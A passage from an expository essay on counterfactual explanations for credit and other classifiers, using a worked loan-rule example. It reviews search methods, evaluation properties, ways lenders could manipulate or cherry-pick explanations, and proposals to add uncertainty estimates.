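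The search also treated race as a number and returned fractions and negative values. The researchers fixed this by running it once for each permitted value and keeping the nearer result. In the final explanations, both black students in the sample would have needed to be white and to score higher in the exam, which revealed that the network used race.

### DiCE, Growing Spheres, FACE and NICE

DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), by Mothilal and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its objective adds their average prediction penalty to their average distance from the original case, and subtracts a term for diversity. For two counterfactuals at a distance δ from each other, the diversity term is 1 − 1/(1 + δ)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if δ is 1. Unlike the prediction penalty above, this one drops to zero once the output is safely past the threshold,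 so turning a clear approval into a near-certain one does not lower it further. A final step undoes small changes that are not needed for approval.

In tests on 500 cases from each of the four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when the researchers asked for ten. On the reoffending data, none of the simpler methods tested could find more than six. This diversity put DiCE's counterfactuals further from the original cases. Christodoulou and Sun (2026) report in *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* that practitioners use DiCE heavily and that it is part of Microsoft's Azure platform, but that it can be slow.

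Growing Spheres looks for the counterfactual with the shortest straight-line distance from the applicant. It samples random points around the applicant and widens the area until one of them gets the other outcome. It needs only the model's outputs, so it works for models such as random forests, whose predictions change in jumps. If we measure income and debt in thousands, the nearest counterfactual for the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 is an income of 42 and a debt of 11.

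FACE (Feasible and Actionable Counterfactual Explanations) uses only cases that exist in the data. It links similar cases, then looks for a short path along these links from the applicant to someone with the desired outcome, staying in well-populated regions of the data. The applicant can then see the intermediate steps as well as the final case.

NICE (Nearest Instance Counterfactual Explanations) starts with the most similar existing case that has the desired outcome. It copies that case's values into the applicant's record one feature at a time and stops when the outcome changes. If the nearest approved customer has an income of 52 and a debt of 12, copying the income is enough, because the applicant would then score 5.2 − 3 − 2 = 0.2. *The Effect of Data Poisoning on Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) describes a simpler method, which returns the nearest case with the desired outcome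 unchanged. The result is certain to be plausible, but it may differ from the applicant in many features.

### Ten tests for a counterfactual

Sokol and colleagues list ten properties that researchers commonly want. The failing examples in this table are made up, and several use the loan rule and the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15.

| Property | What it requires | A counterfactual that fails |
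|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model gives the desired outcome | An income of 49, which still scores −0.1 |
| Similarity | The overall change is small | An income of 90, when 50 would do |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Slight changes to twelve features |
| Plausibility | Such cases occur in the data | A debt of −5 |
| Connectedness | A known case with the same outcome is close by, with no decision boundary in between | An isolated approval surrounded by refusals |
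| Discriminativeness | It is clearly distinct from similar cases with another outcome | A profile that as many defaulters as repayers share |
| Robustness | It survives realistic changes to the data and the model | An income of exactly 50, if retraining moves the threshold to 51 |
| Stability | Similar people get similar counterfactuals | A small cut in debt for one applicant and a doubled income for her near-twin |
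| Feasibility | A path through existing cases leads to it | An income of 300, when nobody in the data earns between 90 and 250 |
| Actionability | The person can carry it out | Being ten years younger |

No counterfactual can do best on every test. The most similar one lies right on the decision boundary, where it is least robust and hardest to tell apart from refusals. The best choice also depends on the reader. Christodoulou and Sun point out that an applicant can't act on "if you were younger", but that anyone checking the model for fairness can learn from this counterfactual that the model uses age. It might also prompt the applicant to ask questions.

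Researchers also measure the same property in different ways, often with a distance chosen for convenience. Sokol and colleagues warn that a method can look good simply because its designers used the same flawed distance to generate the counterfactuals and to evaluate them.

### Whether counterfactuals are faithful

Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes is about explanations that use a second, simpler model, which agrees with the black box only some of the time. Supporters of counterfactuals also have doubts about such models. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) say they are useful for teaching trained professionals how a complex system behaves and might fail, but repeat George Box's maxim that all models are wrong. Wachter and colleagues add that simple models fitted around a single case can give very different estimates of a variable's importance,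 even when there is only one variable.

Explaining a decision with a counterfactual requires no second model. The lender can check each counterfactual by running the network on it once, and discard any that doesn't change the decision before the applicant sees it. Mothilal and colleagues conclude that counterfactuals are always truthful about the underlying model. Sokol and colleagues object that post hoc methods in general cannot accurately capture how a model makes its decisions. Both claims can be right, because a valid counterfactual gives one of the model's outputs correctly without showing how the model arrived at it.

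Rudin's argument in its original form therefore does not apply to counterfactuals, but three problems remain. First, a single run of the model can't show that a change is the smallest that would work. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that an income of 50 would have got her the loan, but the network would also have approved her at 43. The lender's statement is true, but she may spend years raising her income by seven thousand more than she needed to. Proving that no smaller change exists requires ruling out every nearer application. This takes a line of algebra with the loan rule, but with a large network, a search that tries only some of the possibilities can't provide that proof.

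A counterfactual also reveals little about the rest of the model. The white law students received explanations that mentioned only their exam scores, although the network also used race. Wachter and colleagues caution that race may still matter even if a counterfactual leaves it unchanged. Yet people tend to apply an explanation of one case to other, possibly unrelated cases. According to *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, this can make them overconfident.

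This limits how far an applicant can use a counterfactual to contest a decision. Wachter and colleagues hope that people will use counterfactuals to find errors in their records. If a clerk typed an applicant's debt as 15 instead of 5, the applicant would notice the error at once from an explanation that she would have got the loan with a debt of 10, but not from one that mentioned only her income. If her record is correct but the model's prediction is wrong, the counterfactual still describes how to get a different decision from the model. Christodoulou and Sun warn that such advice can compound the model's mistake.

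The third problem is that one decision usually has many valid counterfactuals, so somebody has to choose among them. The applicant generally can't run the model herself, so unless an auditor has access to it, she also has to trust the lender's claim that the chosen counterfactual is valid.

### Counterfactuals that the data do not support

Researchers who try to fool image classifiers look for the smallest change to a picture that changes its label. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that they use the same search to find counterfactuals. In images, it typically finds a change to many pixels that people can hardly see, which is a valid counterfactual but explains nothing. They suggest that this happens because the altered picture lies slightly outside the range of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must be possible as well as close, and that more research is needed before anyone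 can rely on counterfactuals to explain image classification.

The grade average of 8.4 is a similar failure in tabular data. Limiting each feature to the range seen in training prevents such results, but an application with only ordinary values can still be unlike any real one. For such an application, the model's output may be an accident of training.

Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a training case that the model classifies correctly, and the model's prediction stays the same along the whole path. In one of their illustrations, a small random forest was 98% accurate on new cases but predicted one class in a small pocket that contained no training cases and was surrounded by the other class. A counterfactual found in this pocket would be unjustified.

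To find out how common such pockets are, they measured the distance from each test case to the nearest correctly classified training case with the other outcome. They sampled many points within that distance and kept those for which the model predicted the other outcome. They then linked close neighbours into chains and checked whether each chain connected to a training case, widening the area if necessary.

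A second experiment tested three search methods on the cases at greatest risk, where over a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. The last column gives the results for Growing Spheres.

| Data and model | Cases with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Justified results in the cases at greatest risk |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, random forest | 41% | 63% |
| Artificial "half-moons", random forest | 37% | 67% |
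| Boston housing, random forest | 63% | 84% |
| Boston housing, support vector classifier | 29% | 93% |
| Reoffending, random forest | 81% | 94% |

The 81% figure for reoffending means only that at least one unjustified counterfactual exists near most people. Growing Spheres returned a justified counterfactual 94% of the time even in the cases at greatest risk, which means far fewer people would receive an unjustified one. The other two methods, which do not minimise straight-line distance, did at least as well in every row. Laugel and colleagues infer that a search can gain connectedness by giving up some closeness.

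They also recommend using the training data in the search, as FACE and NICE do, although an outside auditor may not have the data. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals, because its boundary is a single straight line or plane.

An unjustified counterfactual is still valid, because the current model will approve the applicant if she matches it exactly. But she may miss a small pocket of approvals by earning slightly more or less than the explanation specified, and the lender has no evidence that people in that pocket repay. Finding the pocket is useful to the lender's own engineers, because it shows them a fault in the model.

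### Models trained to mislead the search

An unscrupulous lender could build a model whose counterfactuals are all valid but hide easier ones. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) imagine an auditor who checks whether men and women need to make equally large changes to get a loan. The lender wants to pass this audit and still favour men.

The lender jointly trains a network and a small nudge to the data, such as adding half a year to a man's age. A search from a man's true record stops at a distant counterfactual, about as far away as those for women, but a search from the nudged record finds a much nearer one. The auditor therefore sees equal treatment, while the lender can apply the nudge and offer men the easier change.

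The researchers tested this on German credit data and on data about violent crime in American communities. In the crime data, they compared mostly black communities with all others. With Wachter and colleagues' search, the average distance was 35.7 for mostly black communities and 35.3 for the rest, so the model seemed fair. After the nudge, the distance for the rest fell twentyfold, to 1.8. For DiCE and two other methods, the distance on the crime data fell by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.5. On the credit data, it fell by a factor of about two for all four methods. The manipulated models were between 78% and 81% accurate on the crime data, compared with 81% for an ordinary network, so low accuracy would not reveal the manipulation.

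Checking that each counterfactual is valid would not expose the lender, since they all are. Slack and colleagues tried three defences. Starting the search from a randomly altered record cut the advantage to 1.2 times, but the network trained against this defence was only 75% accurate. A network with a quarter of the parameters was also much harder to manipulate, but accuracy fell from 80% to 72%. Searching over fewer features helped too, with little loss of accuracy.

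The attack works only if the lender knows which search method the auditor will use and that method gradually improves on a starting point. FACE does not work this way. Slack and colleagues tested only neural networks, not decision trees or rule lists. They suggest using the most compact model that is accurate enough, which brings them somewhat closer to Rudin's position.

### Conflicting counterfactuals for one decision

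A lender can mislead applicants by choosing among accurate counterfactuals, without specially training a model. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one application from an Australian credit dataset and finds that their explanations vary widely.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example of how a lender might exploit this. A 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000 applies for a loan, and the lender refuses her. Two of her valid counterfactuals are:

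- an income of €28,000, and being a man
- an income of €26,000, a permanent job, and being 31

The counterfactual that involves her sex ranks first by number of changed features, with two changes against three, but second by straight-line distance after scaling, at 1.044 against 1.025. Both rankings are standard, so a lender that wants to hide its use of sex can look at the candidates first and then announce the ranking that puts its preferred one on top.

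Hinns and colleagues define an explanation as cherry-picked if it does not rank first under the procedure the provider really used. They ask whether an auditor could detect this, given full access to the procedure, partial access, or only the explanations. Detection was extremely limited even with full access, because ordinary variation between acceptable procedures often changed the closeness, plausibility and sparsity of the explanations more than cherry-picking did.

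One answer is to give people several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues suggest and DiCE does automatically. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* notes that this can benefit loan applicants. Having several counterfactuals also makes it more likely that applicants can make at least one of the suggested changes. But the lender still chooses which counterfactuals to show and could leave out every one that mentions sex.

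Hinns and colleagues would rather restrict that choice beforehand, through standard procedures and reproducible explanations. A regulator could require the lender to register its search method, distance measure and random starting points before it decides any applications. An auditor could then rerun the search for a sample of applicants and compare the results. This would make cherry-picking harder, but Hinns and colleagues caution that reproducing an explanation does not prove that the lender followed its stated procedure or disclosed everything it found. If the loan rule were published, applicants could calculate the counterfactuals themselves instead of depending on the lender's selection.

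## The case for adding uncertainty estimates to counterfactuals

Growing Spheres and similar searches stop as soon as the model's answer changes. A loan applicant who receives the resulting counterfactual can't tell whether the lender has ever dealt with anyone who fits it, or whether such people usually repay. Uncertainty estimates may help with both. If epistemic uncertainty is low at the counterfactual, the model probably learned from many similar cases. If aleatoric uncertainty is low there, nearly all such cases had the same outcome, so the counterfactual is a clear approval or refusal.

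Schut and colleagues give the example of a landlord whose house, according to a model, is unlikely to sell for $300,000. Rebuilding the garage as 100 small rooms might change the prediction, but no real house looks like that, so epistemic uncertainty should be high. A house that one buyer would value above $300,000 and another below it is realistic but borderline, so its aleatoric uncertainty is high. The landlord would learn little from either counterfactual.

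### The price of a more certain approval

Under the loan rule, the applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 reaches a probability of 0.5 if she cuts her debt to 10. If the lender instead looks for a counterfactual with a probability of at least 0.8, she needs a score of at least ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Solving 4 − 0.2 × debt − 2 = 1.39 gives a debt of about 3.1, so she must cut her debt by 11.9 thousand instead of 5 thousand.

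| Target probability | Entropy (bits) | Debt needed, at an income of 40 | Income needed, at a debt of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.73 | 0.84 | 5 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 3.1 | 63.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | impossible | 72 |

She has to cut her debt to 5 before the rule gives her the same probability of repaying as it originally gave her of defaulting. Even with no debt, her probability of repaying is only 0.88, so she cannot reach 0.9 by paying off debt.

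The extra repayments give her a margin. With a debt of 3.1, her income could fall by almost 14 thousand before the lender refused her, whereas with a debt of 10 any fall would lead to a refusal. But the lender approves everyone at or above 0.5, so reducing her debt to 10 is enough today. If the lender mentions only the safer figure, she may spend years paying off 6.9 thousand more than necessary. It could tell her both figures and let her decide how much margin she wants.

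### Ensembles and greedy changes

Schut and colleagues get their uncertainty estimates from an ensemble of neural networks. They want a counterfactual x′ that would be a likely member of the desired class y′, and Bayes' rule splits this likelihood into two factors:

p(x′ | y′) ∝ p(y′ | x′) × p(x′)

The first factor is the probability of the desired outcome, which any classifier estimates. The second is how common cases like x′ are. Other researchers estimate this by training a separate generative model, which learns what the data look like. Schut and colleagues instead use the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, reasoning that its members agree near the training data and disagree further away.

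Schut and colleagues prove that the search can minimize the ensemble's total uncertainty by raising the probability of the desired outcome, so it needs no separate uncertainty penalty. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is lowest when the ensemble gives that outcome a probability of 1, and total uncertainty and both its parts are then zero.

In practice the search stops at some threshold below 1, and the proof does not determine how the remaining uncertainty divides into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Suppose an ensemble of five networks gives an applicant a mean probability of 0.8, for a total uncertainty of 0.72 bits. This uncertainty is all aleatoric if every network outputs 0.8, but all epistemic if four output 1 and the fifth outputs 0, in which case the advice depends on which network is right. With a threshold of 0.99, the total is at most 0.08 bits, so both kinds are small. A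 lender that sets the threshold at 0.8 should also check the split.

Schut and colleagues adapt their search from an attack designed to fool image classifiers. At each step, the algorithm finds the feature that most affects the loss and changes it by a fixed amount. It stops when the ensemble's mean probability passes the threshold. The user can lock features that nobody can change, set a permitted range for the others, and limit how often the algorithm changes each one.

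With the loan rule, steps of one thousand, a threshold of 0.8 and a limit of ten changes per feature, the algorithm would first reduce the debt, because a thousand of debt counts twice as much as a thousand of income. After ten steps the debt is 5 and can't be changed further. Four more steps raise the income to 44, and the score is then 4.4 − 1 − 2 = 1.4. The search has no distance penalty, so it keeps changes small only by always taking the most effective step.

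The researchers compared their method with the original attack and with a method by Van Looveren and Klaise, which uses an extra network to steer the search towards a typical member of the desired class. They measured realism with two more networks, one trained to reconstruct cases of the desired class and the other to reconstruct cases of the original class. The score is the first network's reconstruction error divided by the second's, so lower is better.

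| Data | Measure | Schut and colleagues | Van Looveren and Klaise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Realism score | 0.98 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| | Size of change | 38.3 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Breast cancer | Realism score | 0.89 | 2.81 | 1.06 |
| | Size of change | 2.57 | 1.27 | 1.23 |
| Boston housing | Realism score | 0.85 | 2.55 | 1.50 |
| | Size of change | 1.47 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Their counterfactuals were the most realistic on all three datasets, but on the two tabular ones the changes were about twice as large as the other methods'. The loan rule involves the same trade-off between realism and small changes. The comparison on the cancer data may overstate their method's advantage, because Van Looveren and Klaise's method did worse in their reproduction than its designers had reported. They also didn't measure ambiguity separately or ask people to judge the results. On the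 digits, realism stopped improving once the ensemble had about ten networks.

### Explaining why a model is uncertain

A refused applicant wants a different answer, but a doctor or a data scientist may want to know why the model is unsure of its answer. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) describes Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that looks for the smallest realistic change to the input that would make the model certain, whatever its answer would then be.

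CLUE needs a generative model called a variational autoencoder, which has two parts. An encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder turns such a list back into a record. Because the autoencoder learned from real records, the decoder tends to produce realistic ones. CLUE starts from the compressed form of the original case x₀ and adjusts z step by step to minimise

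H(x_z) + d(x_z, x₀)

Here x_z is the decoded record, H is the classifier's uncertainty about it, and d is a weighted sum of the changes to its features.

The loan rule shows how CLUE differs from an ordinary counterfactual. The applicant's entropy would fall from 0.84 to 0.72 bits if she cut her debt by 11.9 thousand or increased it by 1.9 thousand, since more debt makes a refusal more certain. If both records were equally realistic, CLUE would favour the larger debt because it is the smaller change. This wouldn't help her get a loan, but the lender's staff would learn that a slightly larger debt would have made her case clearer.

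Antorán and colleagues suggest using CLUE only when the model is uncertain, and explaining confident predictions with ordinary methods. When uncertainty is high, a doctor could look at the unusual features behind it. A data scientist could find out which groups have too few records and collect more.

"Getting a CLUE: A Method for Explaining Uncertainty Estimates" reports a test of whether CLUE helps people predict a model's certainty. The participants were 40 graduate students in machine learning, ten for each of four methods of choosing examples. Each student saw a case on which the model was uncertain and a comparison case on which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The cases came from data on reoffending and on law students' grades. Students were right 82% of the time when CLUE generated the comparison case, and 62% when it was chosen either by other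 people or at random. With a simpler method that takes one step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest, they were right 53% of the time, little better than guessing. These students knew far more about models than most loan officers do, and they were predicting the model's certainty, not using it to make decisions.

The researchers also tested whether CLUE reduces real uncertainty or only exploits quirks of the classifier. Nobody knows the true uncertainty of real data, so they trained a generative model on each of five datasets, sampled artificial records from it, and treated the model as the truth. For each of the two kinds of uncertainty, they scored every method on how much uncertainty it removed and how small its changes were. CLUE was best in four of the ten tests and tied for best in one more. When they scored realism instead of the size of the changes, it was best in six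 and tied in another. CLUE did best on the handwritten digits, which have 784 features. A method that replaces selected features with their expected values beat it on the law school data, which have four features.

CLUE also depends on its autoencoder. If the autoencoder is too simple, it cannot reproduce unusual features, so encoding and decoding a record alone makes it look more ordinary. CLUE then highlights features that the autoencoder lost, whether or not they made the classifier uncertain. Antorán and colleagues found that larger autoencoders reduced the problem. A follow-up, *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021), extends CLUE to produce sets of explanations within a chosen distance of the original case and adds a version that summarises them for people auditing a model.

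### Energy and prediction sets

Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, object to using such auxiliary models to make counterfactuals realistic, because the result may show what the auxiliary model learned about the data instead of what the classifier learned. Their method, ECCCo, uses only the classifier. It adds two terms to the usual penalties for missing the desired outcome and for distance from the original input.

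The first term in ECCCo is an energy calculated from the classifier's raw scores. It is low for cases that are typical of what the classifier has learned about the desired class, so low energy plays a similar role to low epistemic uncertainty. The second term uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single answer with a set of possible outcomes. The sets are made large enough to contain the true outcome at a chosen average rate, such as 95%. For a borderline applicant, the set would contain both repayment and default, and ECCCo penalises sets with more than one member.

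The resulting counterfactuals are only as plausible as the classifier's representation of the data. If a lender's network has learned an absurd representation of good borrowers, CLUE's autoencoder might hide this, while ECCCo should reveal it. That would be useful to the lender's engineers, but less so to an applicant, unless she wants to contest the network's decision.

### Properties as limits on uncertainty

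These methods use uncertainty to improve one or two properties of a counterfactual. Sokol and Hüllermeier (2025), in *All You Need for Counterfactual Explainability*, argue that it could replace most of the separate measures researchers now use. They later revised the paper with Thies, adding precise definitions, a search method and experiments. Of the ten properties in the earlier list, they express six in terms of uncertainty:

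| Property | Form in terms of uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Validity | A high probability of the desired outcome, and so low total uncertainty |
| Plausibility | Low epistemic uncertainty at the counterfactual |
| Connectedness | Low epistemic uncertainty on average around the counterfactual |
| Discriminativeness | Low aleatoric uncertainty at the counterfactual |
| Robustness | Low uncertainty, including aleatoric, around the counterfactual |
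| Feasibility | Low epistemic uncertainty around every step of the path to it |

Stability has no separate formulation, but they expect it to follow from robustness. Sparsity requires counting the changed features, and actionability requires someone to list the features a person can change. Because uncertain points lie near the decision boundary, they tried to approximate similarity by looking for the most uncertain point that still has the desired outcome, but this worked badly.

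FACE keeps a path realistic by using only existing cases as steps. If a method limits epistemic uncertainty instead, a step can be any point where that uncertainty is low, so the lender doesn't have to show an applicant another customer's record. Ideally, epistemic uncertainty stays low along the whole path, while aleatoric uncertainty rises where the path crosses the decision boundary and falls again towards the end.

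The search has two stages. Let p be the probability of the desired outcome, and let EU and AU be the epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, added up over random points near the current candidate. The distance-aware version of the search maximises

- while p is below 0.5: log p − λ₁ exp(EU)
- once p reaches 0.5: log p − λ₁ exp(EU) − λ₂ exp(AU) − λ₂ (D₁ + D₂)

D₁ is the sum of the changes to the features and D₂ is the straight-line distance. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. A version without distance replaces the last term with a reward for having a highly ambiguous point nearby, which should keep the candidate close to the boundary. The exponentials stop log p from dominating early in the search, when p is tiny.

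The loan rule suggests a reason to leave aleatoric uncertainty out at first. The entropy of the applicant's prediction rises from 0.84 bits to 1 as she approaches the boundary, and falls only after she crosses it. A search that penalised ambiguity from the start might push her back towards a more certain refusal, as CLUE could.

### The experiments on nine datasets

Sokol and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets, including credit, reoffending, house price and medical data, after removing non-continuous features. They estimated uncertainty with ensembles of 20 neural networks trained with DARE, a method meant to make the estimates more reliable. For comparison, they ran Growing Spheres, DiCE, FACE and CLUE. CLUE found counterfactuals only on the reoffending dataset, perhaps because its search does not aim for a different outcome.

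The results for the FICO credit data are fairly typical. Lower is better in every column except the first.

| Method | Mean probability of the desired outcome | Distance from the original case | Distance to the nearest known case | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 0.51 | 3.3 | 0.8 | not reported |
| DiCE | 0.75 | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| FACE | 0.60 | 2.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.98 | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
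| Uncertainty plus distance | 0.66 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The uncertainty-only version gave the desired outcome the highest probability on eight of the nine datasets, and it did well on discriminativeness. But its counterfactuals were far from the original cases, and similar people could get very different ones. They were also far from any known case, with average distances ranging from 3.5 on the credit data to 780 on the cancer data. These distances are a problem for the method because its central idea is that low epistemic uncertainty keeps a counterfactual close to known data. Sokol and colleagues point out that plausibility is usually measured as a distance, which puts any method that ignores distance at a disadvantage. Another possible explanation is that the networks make similar predictions where they have no data, which would mean the uncertainty estimates are at fault.

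Adding distance fixed much of the problem. On eight datasets, the average distance to the nearest known case fell to between 0.07 and 1.8, but on the cancer data it stayed above 750, compared with 0.8 for DiCE. Sokol and colleagues call this version the most stable, but in their detailed results another method was more stable on seven of the nine datasets.

The repair removed much of the certainty that the method was supposed to provide. On the reoffending data, the mean probability of the desired outcome fell from 0.99 to 0.56. On the *Titanic* passenger data, it fell from 0.99 to 0.51, so those counterfactuals barely crossed the boundary. Someone still has to decide how much distance to accept for a given amount of certainty, as with the debts of 10 and 3.1.

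The high scores for discriminativeness are also weak evidence. The test assigns each nearby known case to the original case or its counterfactual, whichever is closer, and counts how often this gives the right class. Sokol and colleagues admit that a counterfactual right next to the boundary can score well on this test, even though it is ambiguous by definition.

The results also depended on the type of ensemble. When the researchers repeated the single-property tests with an ordinary ensemble instead of DARE, the choice of property made almost no difference. On the credit data, searches for validity, plausibility, connectedness and feasibility all ended at an average distance of 5.5 from the original case. The researchers conclude that uncertainty had little effect on the search in these tests. A lender that already has an ordinary ensemble may therefore gain little by adding uncertainty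 terms to the search.

CLUE, ECCCo, the method of Schut and colleagues, and the search by Sokol and colleagues all follow the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each feature. These methods don't work for an auditor who can only submit applications and see the model's outputs, or for a lender that rents a model with the same restricted access.

### Uncertainty at the case being explained

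The methods so far mostly ask how certain the model is at the counterfactual. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, measure uncertainty at the original case and use it to decide what sort of explanation to give:

1. If epistemic uncertainty is high, give no ordinary explanation, and tell the user that the model lacks data on such cases.
2. Otherwise, if aleatoric uncertainty is high, give a counterfactual.
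3. Otherwise, give a feature-importance explanation, which lists how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

The first step would apply to the unusual applicant with an income of 400 and a debt of 195. Explaining how the rule arrived at his 0.27 chance of repaying would make that figure look better founded than it is. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example from data on types of glass, where the sample with the highest epistemic uncertainty was an outlier on the two features that supposedly explained its classification. But withholding the explanation does not help the applicant if he is still refused. An estimate too uncertain to explain is probably also too uncertain to base a decision on, so the lender should pass his case to a loan officer.

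The choice between a counterfactual and a list of important features depends on how close the counterfactual is and how stable the list is. Zhu and colleagues argue that the model's answer changes easily where the classes overlap, so a counterfactual should be nearby, while a list of important features would be long and unstable. Where the classes are well separated, they expect a short, stable list. They tested this on ten tabular datasets with three ways of estimating uncertainty. With an estimate based on each case's nearest neighbours, higher aleatoric uncertainty went with closer counterfactuals on every dataset, with rank correlations from −0.45 to −0.89. With an ensemble of decision trees, the correlations ranged from −0.69 to +0.30.

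Feature-importance explanations were generally less stable where aleatoric uncertainty was higher, though the link was often weak. With the nearest-neighbour estimate, the link usually became stronger when the researchers excluded the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty. On wine data, for example, the correlation rose from −0.31 to 0.52.

Zhu and colleagues call a counterfactual robust if it is close to the original case. This is an unusual use of the word, and it makes their first result much less surprising, because a case near a class boundary is already close to the other side. Closeness also doesn't show whether the counterfactual would still work if the model changed slightly. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 10.5 needs to pay off only 500 to be approved, but that puts her exactly on the boundary, where Schut and colleagues would consider the counterfactual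 ambiguous.

Their counterfactuals may not be valid. They define the counterfactual as the nearest training case whose recorded outcome differs from the model's prediction for the original case. About 27% of past customers with incomes near 40 and debts near 15 repaid their loans. The repayer nearest to the refused applicant might have almost exactly her income and debt, in which case the rule would refuse that person too. This is most likely to happen where the classes overlap, which is where the protocol recommends counterfactuals.

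For recourse, the protocol gives counterfactuals to the wrong people. A woman with an income of 40 and a debt of 25 has only a 0.05 probability of repaying, so aleatoric uncertainty is low. If the lender has plenty of similar records, she gets a list showing that her debt counted heavily against her. She is not told that she would have got the loan with a debt of 10, although she needs a target more than the applicant who is 500 short, because she has much further to go.

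A lender could still keep the useful part of the protocol by checking epistemic uncertainty at both the application and the counterfactual. If it is high at the application, a loan officer should decide. If it is high only at the counterfactual, the lender should search for another counterfactual where it is lower. Aleatoric uncertainty at the counterfactual then indicates how close the decision is likely to be if the applicant makes exactly the changes described.

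## The case for combining transparency, uncertainty estimates and counterfactuals

A lender could run the same checks on a model that people can read. Sokol and colleagues think it should, because they see transparency and measuring uncertainty as "different views of the same underlying idea". They say each strengthens the other.

### Two views of one idea

Every uncertainty estimate depends on assumptions about the form of the model. Under a straight-line rule, for instance, predictions become more certain further from the boundary, even where the lender has no records. The designer of a transparent model chooses its form openly, so others can see and object to its assumptions. In a neural network, the assumptions are often implicit. Sokol and colleagues warn that an estimate added afterwards may not match how the model works, just as a post hoc explanation may not be faithful to it.

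Transparency also benefits from uncertainty estimates. Someone who reads the loan rule can't tell that the lender has never dealt with anyone like the man with an income of 400 and a debt of 195. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty would show this.

The first half of this argument requires a model with explicit assumptions, but people need not be able to read the model. A Gaussian process is a flexible statistical model whose assumptions are fully explicit and which gives an uncertainty for every prediction. Hardly anyone could follow one of its predictions by hand, because each depends on all the training records. The CORELS rule list for predicting arrests is only four lines long, but it gives no uncertainty. A model can therefore have either transparency or uncertainty estimates without the other. Sokol and colleagues' argument doesn't support their claim that transparency is necessary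 for a strong notion of uncertainty, though the two may still work well together.

Sokol and Hüllermeier first made the argument in February 2025, in a position paper without experiments whose title began "All You Need". The revised paper keeps the claim about two views of one idea but puts it in the discussion, after the experiments. It also treats distance as a second basic concept that uncertainty cannot replace. The new title is more modest, describing uncertainty as a "principled foundation" and counterfactuals as a "case study".

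The experiments in the revised paper used only ensembles of neural networks, not transparent models. Sokol and colleagues attribute this to practical constraints and say that transparent models still lack dedicated techniques for reliably measuring the two kinds of uncertainty. They also write that their findings demonstrate how uncertainty relates to transparent modelling, but experiments on neural networks can't demonstrate that. Combining transparency, uncertainty estimates and counterfactuals remains a proposal, and each part needs to be checked separately.

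### The closest approved point

The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores −1 under the loan rule, so she needs one more point. If her income changes by a and her debt by b, her score changes by 0.1a − 0.2b. The shortest route to the boundary runs at a right angle to it, which means changing each feature in proportion to its weight: a = 0.1t and b = −0.2t for some number t. Her score then rises by 0.01t + 0.04t = 0.05t. Setting this equal to 1 gives t = 20, so her income rises by 2 and her debt falls by 4. The length of this change is

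√(2² + 4²) = √20 ≈ 4.47

No shorter change can work. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, 0.1a − 0.2b is at most √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224 times the length of the change, so she needs a length of at least 1/0.224 ≈ 4.47 to gain a full point. To reach the safer target of a 0.8 probability of repaying, she needs 2.39 more points. By the same calculation, the shortest change that achieves this has a length of 10.7 and takes her to an income of 44.8 and a debt of 5.5.

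The nearest counterfactual still depends on the measure of distance. When we divided each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, it was an income of 50 with no change in debt. But once someone has chosen a measure, anyone with the rule can find the smallest change and prove that it is the smallest.

The rule can also show that no counterfactual exists. An applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 5 scores −1.5. If she can't raise her income, her best option is to pay off all her debt, which raises her score only to 1.5 − 0 − 2 = −0.5. The lender can therefore truthfully tell her that paying off debt won't get her this loan. A search that tries only some changes and finds none that work can't establish this.

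### Trees, additive models and scoring systems

A decision tree divides applicants into boxes, one for each leaf. To find the closest counterfactual, the lender takes each leaf that approves loans, finds the point in it nearest to the applicant, and compares the distances. Suppose it uses this made-up tree with five leaves:

| Leaf | Income | Debt | Past customers | Repaid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
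| A | under 45 | up to 9 | 400 | 260 | approve |
| B | under 45 | over 9 | 900 | 243 | refuse |
| C | 45 to under 70 | up to 14 | 4 | 3 | approve |
| D | 45 to under 70 | over 14 | 300 | 105 | refuse |
| E | 70 or more | any | 500 | 400 | approve |

Our applicant is in leaf B. She can reach leaf A by cutting her debt to 9, a change of 6. She can reach leaf C with an income of 45 and a debt of 14, a change of √(5² + 1²) = 5.1, and leaf E with an income of 70, a change of 30. Leaf C is the closest. Leaf B also gives the full reason for her refusal, because the tree refuses everyone with an income under 45 and a debt over 9.

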